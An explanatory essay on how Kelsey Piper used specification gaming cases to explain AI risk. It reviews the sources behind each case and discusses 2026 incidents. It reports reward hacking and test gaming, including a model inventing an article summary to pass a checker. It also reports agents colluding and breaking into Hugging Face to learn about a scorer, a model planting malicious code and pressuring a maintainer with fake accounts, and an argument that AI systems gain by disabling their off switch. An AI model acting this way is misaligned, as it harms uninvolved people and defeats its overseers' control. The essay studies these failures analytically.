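# Kelsey Piper's use of specification gaming examples to explain AI alignment

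## Specification gaming and Piper's 2018 explainer in Vox

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system meets the literal objective its designers set without achieving what they intended. By the end of 2018, researchers had collected dozens of real cases. That December, the journalist Kelsey Piper used several of them in a long article for the American news site Vox to explain to general readers why some computer scientists think advanced AI could be dangerous. The cases are mostly small and rather funny, and much of the argument over explaining AI risk this way is about how much they differ from the threat to humanity that the article discussed.

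The best-known case involves CoastRunners, a video game in which the player steers a speedboat round a course. It was among the games that the AI company OpenAI was training programs to play in 2016. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

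Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more points than human players, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

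The program had learned by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. Such a program starts out acting more or less at random. When a series of actions earns reward (here, points), the training procedure adjusts the program to take those actions more often in similar situations. After many rounds, the actions that earned the most reward remain. Nothing in the procedure refers to racing, so if a stray pass through the lagoon scored well, training would make such passes more common, whether or not the boat ever reached the finish line.

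### Proxies, hacks and the alignment problem

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Clark and Amodei argued more generally that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Today's language models learn from proxies too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing automated tests for working code.

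A proxy can work well until a system optimizes for it. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), a talk that opens with the CoastRunners boat, bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A proxy seems reasonable because it correlates with the true objective over some ordinary range of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when pursuing the proxy takes the system outside that range and makes it do worse at the true objective. Among people playing CoastRunners in the usual way, points probably do track racing skill. Hardly anyone circles in a lagoon for the whole game, so nobody had reason to notice that the correlation breaks down there.

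Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a more mechanical explanation in *Specification gaming*, a post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They attribute the boat's failure to bad reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a task) small rewards on the way to the goal, because a single reward at the finish is hard to find by trial and error. Some shaping is safe. Suppose the designer assigns every situation a number Φ, higher for situations nearer the goal, and gives the agent a reward of Φ(new) − Φ(old) at each step. These "potential-based" rewards add up to zero over any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing by returning to where it began. (This ignores the discount that most algorithms apply to later rewards; the formula has a version that allows for it.) The targets in the lagoon gave their full reward on every pass, which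 made circling the best policy available.

In both accounts the boat circles, but they differ on where the reward for hitting targets came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a shaping reward given to the agent, which suggests that somebody added it as a hint. In Clark and Amodei's first-hand account, it was the game's own scoring system, which OpenAI used unchanged. On that account, OpenAI adopted a plausible reward made for human players, rather than writing a bad one, and did not foresee what else would score.

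Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a system trained on a reward signal gets the reward in an unintended way, so the boat is an example of both. In practice, people use the term more loosely. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training.

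One of their own tests shows why the wider term is useful. A language model had to complete a set of tasks, one of which was to summarise an article, but the file meant to contain the article was empty. The researchers told the model that some code would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing, read the checking code, and made up a summary. The model gamed the specification even though nobody was training it at that point.

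Evolutionary search, like reinforcement learning, produces such results, and many of the older cases come from it. A computer generates many candidate designs, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats, so no single candidate has to learn anything. In 1998 Robert Feldt used this method to evolve a program for landing aircraft in a simulator. According to the summary in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet where Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind collects these cases, the winning program created forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and estimated them as zero, which gave the landing a perfect score.

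Whether this counts as a failure depends on what one wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole is good news for somebody testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to do what its designers specified. For somebody who wants the boat to race, the same behaviour is useless, and the fault lies in the task specification, not the algorithm. The second view is the relevant one for the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Specification gaming is only part of that problem. A system may also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, and Krakovna's spreadsheet links to a separate list of those cases.

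### Krakovna's list

Krakovna announced the spreadsheet on 2 April 2018 in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Krakovna had merged several older lists, kept by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, into a single table with a public form for new submissions. Krakovna estimated that making and maintaining the table had taken about ten hours by the time it reached 50 entries.

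To be included in Krakovna's list, a solution must satisfy the stated objective while flagrantly failing the designer's intent. Krakovna acknowledged that the category was "somewhat vague" but wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Surprise alone does not qualify a solution. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with a move that helped it win a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but its designers had hoped for that kind of ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves and the hacks on one spectrum, and they concede that they have no objective way of telling where one turns into the other. Krakovna therefore judges each submission.

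Each entry has a short description, the names of the people who reported it and a link to the original source, so the list is easy to check. Many of the sources are research papers, but others are only videos or remarks on social media. The source for one entry is a tweet about a home-made neural network driving a robot vacuum cleaner. The owner had rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors, and the machine learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. Since the list includes only cases of gaming, it can show that these failures happen, and in how many different ways, but not how often.

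The list began with 30 cases. Contributors sent in 20 more through the form, and by April 2020 the total was around 60. A later copy, with an entry from 2021, is about the same length. Researchers have meanwhile moved from collecting cases to counting them under controlled conditions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading language models in eight settings designed to encourage specification gaming, and every model did it at least some of the time in most of them.

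Krakovna meant the list partly to persuade people. Those who hear of a single case tend to answer that one could just close that loophole. Krakovna argued that although any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight, fifty of them do not, and that the number of examples makes it harder to believe that fixing loopholes individually is enough.

The wider public found the list in November 2018. Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, published *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) on 11 November. The blogger Jason Kottke wrote about the list at about the same time in *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018), and Boing Boing, which found it through Kottke, called it "incredibly fun-to-read". A batch of new submissions followed. Most of this coverage treated the list as entertainment, but Kottke also compared the cases to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine built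 to amass paperclips ends up turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Kottke had therefore already linked the comic failures to catastrophe when Piper's article came out about six weeks later.

### The Vox article

"The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" appeared on 21 December 2018, two years to the day after OpenAI's post about the boat. Piper wrote it for Future Perfect, a Vox section about how to do the most good. She now writes for the magazine The Argument.

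Piper opens with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk that AI might end or endanger the human race, and then imagines the reaction: "Wait, what?" The opening is fairly clearly written for readers who have heard famous people say alarming things about AI and suspect that their fears come from films. Piper answers that the worry has roots in research and is as old as computing. She acknowledges early on that there are sceptics, and that even people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do.

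Nine questions follow, in roughly the order in which a doubtful reader might raise them:

1. What is AI?
2. Could a computer ever be as smart as a person?
3. How, exactly, could AI wipe people out?
4. When did scientists begin to worry about this?
5. Why not simply switch off a computer that became too powerful?
6. What is anyone doing about the risk now?
7. Is AI really likelier to kill everyone than, say, climate change?
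8. Could AI turn out to be benevolent?
9. How worried should one be?

The gaming examples appear in the third answer, where Piper names Krakovna and retells several entries from the list. They take up only a few paragraphs of a long article, but their placement makes them important. They follow an imagined disaster in which people give an advanced system a harmless-sounding task and it pursues the task at humanity's expense, and they precede a theoretical argument about what almost any capable system would have reason to seek. Of the three, only the examples had already happened, so a reader who finds the scenario far-fetched and the theory too abstract can still look them up.

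In November 2020, the EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), linked to Piper's article as the first reading in its unit on risks from AI. People were still using the unit in July 2025, when two of them complained in the comments that Vox now required a subscription and other readers shared an archived copy.

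Piper wrote about the subject both before and after the explainer. *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018) ran in Vox on 2 November, seven weeks before the explainer and shortly before the burst of attention to Krakovna's list. In 2019 Piper interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, also for Vox. *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022) emphasized how quickly AI was becoming more capable. The fear described in the titles shifted from Musk's to that of AI experts, although Piper had insisted from the start that the risk was not just "a weird worry of Elon Musk".

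## The examples she chose and the experiments behind them

Piper's third answer retells four cases from Krakovna's list in a sentence or two each. Simulated creatures bred to jump turned into poles that flipped over, a program playing *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear, another program put its name on valuable items, and a program playing Q\*bert scored close to a million points. She does not include the CoastRunners boat. The original reports support her accounts of the jumping creatures and Q\*bert much better than the other two.

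### Creatures bred to jump

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague bred the jumping creatures in a computer simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Krcah co-authored, includes the story among anecdotes from people who work on evolutionary search. The design goes back to work Karl Sims published in 1994. Each creature is made of connected blocks, and a small neural network takes in signals from its limbs and turns its joints. The search varies both the body and the network, so a creature's shape can change as freely as its movements.

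Krcah wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, and first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still but scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

To close that loophole, Krcah switched to measuring the height reached by the block that started lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing. But some creatures in the next experiments were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, and Krcah had to watch them move to see why. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled over, which swung the foot into the air.

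Some invented numbers show how a pole beats a jumper. Suppose the jumper is 20 cm tall, with its centre of gravity 10 cm up, and jumps 10 cm. A tower and a top-heavy pole are both 100 cm tall, with centres of gravity at 50 cm and 80 cm. The tower does nothing, but the pole flips, and its foot is 60 cm up when its head hits the ground.

| Creature (all figures invented) | First measure: highest point of centre of gravity | Second measure: highest point of the block that started lowest | Rise of centre of gravity above its starting height |
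|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 20 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Motionless tower | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Flipping pole | 80 cm | 60 cm | about 0 cm |

The last column is closer to what Krcah wanted, and only the jumper scores on it, although a creature that began the test folded up could also score by standing. On the second measure, a pole twice as long gets its foot roughly twice as high, while a jumper can improve only by pushing off harder, so length was easier for the search to find.

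Sims had much the same problem when he scored creatures on their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep going. A tall body starts the test with energy stored in its height, and falling is a simpler way to use that energy than walking. Sims had to let the creatures settle before he began scoring.

Piper's version is close to the source. She writes that the researchers measured how far the creatures' feet rose and that the creatures became tall poles that did flips, which matches Krcah's second measure and its result. She leaves out the small creatures that really jumped. She also leaves out the first measure, so her readers don't learn that the flips appeared only after Krcah had fixed the scoring. That detail would have supported Krakovna's point that fixing loopholes one by one is not enough.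 Piper also says the creatures "learned" to grow into poles, but no single creature learned or grew anything.

### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare. To get the first key, a player must go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. A program acting at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

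Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got around this with a recording of one human game. They started the agent near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few correct actions to earn a reward. Once at least a fifth of its attempts matched the human score for the rest of the game, they moved the starting point back a little, and they repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning. The trained agent scored 74,500 points, more than the 71,500 in the recorded game and more than any previously published system.

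Piper writes that the agent earned a higher score by finding and exploiting a bug that let it force a key to reappear. Salimans and Chen describe the key's return as "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The agent didn't force the key to reappear; it came back because enough time had passed, which let the agent take a different route from the human player's. Salimans and Chen attribute the higher score to extra diamonds. The new route may have helped the agent reach some of them, but Salimans and Chen mention the key in addition to the diamonds and don't say it was the reason the agent collected them.

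The talk of a bug seems to have started at OpenAI, where both researchers worked. In the notes accompanying the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), OpenAI wrote that the agent exploits "a flaw in the emulator", the software that imitates the old Atari console. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* has the same phrase, followed by a warning that the key may be an intentional feature. Salimans and Chen's paper, which gives a different description, came out in the same month as Piper's article, so she can hardly be blamed for following the earlier description. However, even the earlier notes attributed the score to the diamonds.

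If the key is meant to come back, it is hard to see what specification the agent gamed. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, which announced the result in July 2018, presented the game score as what the researchers cared about and described the agent's ability to find solutions the human player had not considered as an advantage. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which despite its title is a copy of a later version of Krakovna's list, gives the intended goal as maximising the score within the rules. Waiting for a key is probably within the rules, which would make the case more like AlphaGo's surprising move than like the boat in the lagoon.

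### The rule that credited itself

In her third example, Piper writes that an AI playing a different game realised it could get more points by falsely inserting its name as the owner of high-value items. She names neither the program nor the game. Her wording almost certainly comes from Krakovna's list, where a "game-playing agent" gains points by "falsely inserting its name as the author of high-value items".

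That entry is about Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He designed it to discover useful concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Eurisko stored each concept or heuristic as a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number, up to 1,000, for how valuable the item had proved, and the My Creator slot named the person or heuristic that had created it. Heuristics could work on other heuristics as well as on concepts, so Eurisko could in principle improve its own methods.

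Lenat gave a first-hand account in *EURISKO* (1983). One of the first rules the program produced, labelled H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. When he looked more closely, he found that whenever a highly rated new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program's rating system then credited H59 for discoveries to which it had contributed nothing.

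Lenat also used Eurisko to design fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. But he reports the H59 episode under the study of heuristics, which he treats as a separate area of work from games. Johnson's magazine-style profile, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which Krakovna's list cites, also separates the two. It opens with the Traveller tournament and ends with the self-crediting rule, as an example of the bugs Lenat had to deal with.

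Eurisko was not playing a game at the time. The "points" were internal ratings, and the name belonged to one rule, not to the whole program. Krakovna's list has another Eurisko entry, about the Traveller fleets, that cites the same article, which is probably why the entry Piper used mentions a game. The version in *Goal Misgeneralisation* no longer mentions one and gives the intended goal as discovering valuable heuristics. Piper repeated an error from her source, though she could have caught it by following the entry's link to Johnson.

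Lenat found this sort of self-crediting particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another rule from the same work stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That rule was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

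### A million points in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert the player hops from cube to cube, changing their colours, and moves to the next level after changing them all. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple kind of evolutionary search from the 1970s on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games, to see whether it could compete with a more specialised method that OpenAI had published the year before.

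Their program started with a neural network that had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, set at random. In each round it made 798 variants by adding small random changes and let each variant play. It then combined the 50 highest scorers, giving the best the most weight, to make the starting point for the next round. The researchers hoped for good play, but the program selected variants only by their scores.

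In one solution, the agent completed the first level normally and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score shot up, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us". Piper quotes them as evidence that researchers sometimes do not know how their system cheated.

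The quotation is accurate but leaves out how unreliable the trick was. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same trained network 30 times with slightly different starting conditions, it scored low in 22 runs. The million-point games raised that network's average to about 263,000, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged only about 16,700 and 5,100. The search had apparently found a series of movements that triggered the bug only from some starting conditions.

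The same experiments turned up another odd way to score in Q\*bert, which Piper could have used and which has a clear explanation. The agent waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to win back the life the agent had lost. The agent repeated this instead of finishing the level.

Players soon learned more about the million-point bug. In late 2018, during the burst of interest in Krakovna's list, Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* reported that players could reproduce it in tool-assisted speedruns, which use software to control a game far more precisely than is possible by hand. If the player steps on certain blocks before the level changes, the end of the level repeats indefinitely and adds points every time. This explains how to trigger the bug, but not what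 is wrong in the code.

It is less clear whether the original arcade game has the bug. Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* summarized a report in The Verge that placed it in a port, a version of the game rewritten for another machine. An anonymous commenter there added that the real version does not have the bug, but this is thin evidence. By the end of the year, players knew part of what three researchers in Freiburg had not known in February.

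### A bad measure, a bug and an altered record

Krcah's simulator worked properly. The pole's foot did swing that high in the simulated world, and the mistake was using foot height to measure jumping. In Q\*bert, the game's own code had a bug. Lehman and colleagues separate these kinds of cases, putting Krcah's creatures under "misspecified fitness functions" and exploited software bugs under "unintended debugging". A fitness function is the score that evolutionary search selects for.

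Sims also bred creatures to jump, and some exploited the second kind of fault. They knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Those creatures did leave the ground, so a better definition of jumping would not have stopped them. Sims had to fix the simulated physics, which would not have helped Krcah.

One can always redescribe a bug as a bad specification. *Goal Misgeneralisation* does this for Sims's jumpers, listing the intended goal as jumping height and the misspecified goal as jumping height "in a physics simulator". This description fits the list's definition of specification gaming, but it doesn't show what someone would have to do to fix the problem.

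Eurisko had a different problem. Lenat's ratings may have been sensible, and the code ran as he had written it, but the rules could edit the records on which their ratings depended. A better rating formula would still have relied on those records, so Lenat needed a barrier between the rules and the code that rated them. There may be nothing to fix in the case of the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

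Piper presents all four as computers doing what people told them to do and not what people wanted. As a general description, this fits three of them well. But she groups a rule-based program from the early 1980s with neural networks from 2018 without telling the reader, and her description makes it seem that people only had to say more carefully what they wanted. More careful wording might have prevented the poles in Krcah's experiment, but it would not have kept H59 out of Lenat's records, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues could hardly have written a rule against a bug they didn't know about.

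## Does cheating at games show that advanced AI would be dangerous?

A flipping pole endangers nobody, and neither does a runaway score in Q\*bert. Piper needed several more steps to get from such cases to a threat to humanity. Most of them are in her article, though she doesn't number them:

1. An AI system pursues what its designers measure, which is seldom exactly what they want.
2. This already happens, as the cases on Krakovna's list show.
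3. A more capable system will find more ways to score well, including ways its designers never considered.
4. Some actions help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or preventing a shutdown.
5. A capable enough system will therefore tend to take those actions without any instruction to do so, and people may be in the way.

Piper imagines how an advanced AI system could cause a disaster without hating anyone. People ask it to estimate some number as confidently as possible. More computers would improve the estimate, and the system could use all of them if everybody were dead.

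Piper reports the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's idea, from his paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), that some actions serve almost any goal. She illustrates it with a chess program. Taking a piece brings the program closer to winning, but so would extra computing power, because it could then consider more moves. Stopping someone from turning off the computer in the middle of a game would also help. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals.

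A system's final goal hardly matters to whether disabling its off switch would help it achieve that goal. Suppose a system calculates that it will achieve V if it keeps running and nothing if somebody switches it off, and that the probability of a shutdown is p. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected result is (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, and doing so reduces what it achieves by c, its expected result is V − c, which is better whenever pV is greater than c. V could count chess games won or clicks on an advertisement. But the argument applies only if the system has some representation of the switch, a way of reaching it, and no strong reason within its goal to leave it alone. A program that considers only moves on a chessboard has no representation of a switch, however well it plays.

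### The link to the games

Piper connects this theory to her examples in one sentence. After writing that goal-driven systems will work to preserve themselves, gather resources and become more efficient, she says, "They already do that, but it takes the form of weird glitches in games."

Exploiting a scoring glitch shows that a system found an unintended way to get a high score, but not that it would try to preserve itself. The Q\*bert program repeated a series of movements that scored well, and nothing in its network represented the computer it ran on or the people who could turn it off.

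Eurisko's self-crediting rule comes closest. The rating system happened to favour rules that credited themselves, and the rule's high rating presumably made the program less likely to discard it. But the rule did not foresee its own deletion and act to prevent it.

Omohundro also used the self-crediting rule, but as an example of counterfeit success, comparable to a drug that gives pleasure without any of the things pleasure normally signals. He argued that an advanced system would try to protect itself against such tricks because they interfere with its real goal. He therefore saw the rule as a weakness that better systems would try to remove, rather than an early form of the drives he was predicting.

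Piper's sentence is roughly true of most of her cases if "that" means taking whatever route advances the goal. On this more generous reading, it supports only the first two steps, and the claim about resources and shutdown depends on Omohundro's reasoning alone.

### Bugs, anecdotes and common sense

Software has bugs, and engineers fix them. Krcah and Lenat both fixed their programs and carried on working, although Krcah needed more than one attempt. The consequences of failure are the more important difference, or at least the one that the game examples don't show, because Krcah could run the experiment again.

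A designer doesn't get that chance if the first visible failure is a disaster, so the objection is reassuring only if small failures come first and someone acts on them.

"Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", which Anthropic published in November 2025, reports that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sabotaged code for safety research in some trials, although nobody had trained it to do that. This is better evidence of a link between glitches and danger than anything Piper had in 2018, but the researchers had first given the model information about how to cheat. Some researchers have regarded reward hacking as mainly a nuisance, and Anthropic described it in the paper as a known frustration for users.

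The cases are also anecdotes, from a list that leaves out every run that went well. Piper doesn't need a failure rate to show that the problem exists, and a low rate is little comfort if one failure could be fatal. But anecdotes can't establish the claim that more capable systems will find more unintended ways to reach their goals, because that claim predicts a trend.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected on different grounds in "Enlightenment Now" (2018). He mocked the idea of a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in the New York Times in 2019, doubting that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence and still lack their common sense. Neither was answering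 Piper, since Pinker's book came out ten months before her article and Mitchell was responding to Stuart Russell.

This objection seriously weakens the game examples. The Q\*bert program couldn't misunderstand its instructions, because it had none, so it is poor evidence about a system that can read and discuss what its designers want. The usual reply is that a system could understand an intention without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes very well without serving them. In 2018, that reply was largely hypothetical for AI.

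### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag.

OpenAI allowed an investigation by staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

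Most of the agents wanted a passing score. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer among their reasons for joining.

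OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

Like the CoastRunners boat, these agents pursued a score in a way their designers did not want. But the boat acted only within its game, while the agents attacked a company that had no part in the test.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and most of what had happened during training. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts, and warned that the agents made mistakes the researchers may not have caught.

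### Knowing and doing

The agents' written reasoning is directly relevant to Pinker's objection. Their instructions clearly told them to use only the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical considerations occasionally changed what an agent did. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, while others saw no way to report the problem and didn't look for one.

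The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident that month while testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

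Researchers at UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

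Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, so it may have misunderstood. But its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and a misunderstanding that disappears when the model is asked a direct question is not the kind Pinker described. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

Pinker and Mitchell could answer that they were discussing machines far more intelligent than these. A model's written reasoning also may not accurately reflect why it acted. Still, these models could interpret instructions in context but did not stay within them.

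### Counting the failures

Reports on the 2026 incidents also include some of the counts that Krakovna's list lacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total for the institute's July test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

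| What the researchers counted | Total | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the AISI challenge, all models | 122 | 10 with unsanctioned action |
| Runs of the AISI challenge, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 with unsanctioned action |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's wide search | about 481 million | 4 incidents |
| Agents on the message board at the height of the Hugging Face attack | 533 | over 90 percent joined |

If the two AISI counts cover the same runs, Mythos 5 went out of bounds about one time in five and the other models once in 79 runs. Anthropic's rate is far lower, but most of its 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the test's instructions had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

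The Hugging Face figure has the opposite bias, because it covers only agents that had already found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. The complaint that nobody counts the successes no longer holds, but these numbers depend too much on the test to give a general rate. They also don't establish that gaming rises with capability. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, although they said more often that they were in a test.

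### Resources without self-preservation

Piper's sentence about glitches would be easier to defend today, at least as it applies to resources. Wijk and colleagues classified 66 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour as interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own task but hoped that wider access would prove useful, which is close to what Omohundro predicted.

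Agents did not always try to preserve themselves, however. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. One still had a very large budget left but judged that its chances of passing were close to zero, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." In the earlier algebra, V had fallen to almost zero, so the agent had little reason to keep running.

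Omohundro's argument is consistent with that, but it doesn't explain why the agents worked so hard for one another's scores. They may have done so because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The incident also didn't test whether they would resist a shutdown. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs without warning.

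Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, called the agents' conduct obedience, not rebellion, because they broke out to serve a goal that people had given them. This counts against the kind of AI risk shown in films, but not against the kind Piper describes, which comes from an assigned goal. "Obedience" also overstates how well the agents followed instructions, since they ignored an explicit rule about how to complete the task.

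### A failure of system design

Some commentators mainly blamed the people who set up the test. Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought the incident showed a need for much better evaluation and sandboxing (confining a system to an isolated environment). Marcus (2026) quoted him with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

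This point has considerable merit. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let some of them run for days and connected them all to the same internal service. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does by default.

But OpenAI had already tried one repair. After agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July, the company investigated and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents were communicating again. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and Fernández-Macías attributes the recurrence to behaviour that training had reinforced, which wiping the messages could not remove. The recurrence is the best evidence against treating such failures as ordinary bugs, though a properly isolated system might still have contained them.

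Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report treated the problem as mostly prosaic, and flatly disagreed. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. UK AISI treats the two explanations as compatible. It says test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and the model's behaviour also needs investigating.

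### Piper's position in 2025

Piper had revised her own case before these incidents. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a 2025 review for The Argument, she agrees with about half of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She accepts that people could not contain a system far more intelligent than they are if it had long-term goals and no particular wish to keep humanity alive, just as a five-year-old cannot outwit a parent.

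She no longer uses the game-playing programs in her argument. Instead, she points to a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a journalist and to chatbots that discouraged suicidal users from seeking help. She also acknowledges, as evidence on the other side, that a chatbot will answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time. Both before and after reading the book, she was unsure whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people safe.

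Piper now questions a premise that Omohundro's argument depends on. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligent system without giving it the power to pursue long-term goals. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether companies could build a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and has no further aims. But she notes that companies are already building agents that act independently.

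Piper guesses that current projects will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but not in general. She still concludes that no company should try to build superintelligence and that governments should forbid it. But she doubts the world will give up the promised wealth without proof that such a system is possible, close and beyond control.

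## Do words such as “cheat” and “hack” mislead readers?

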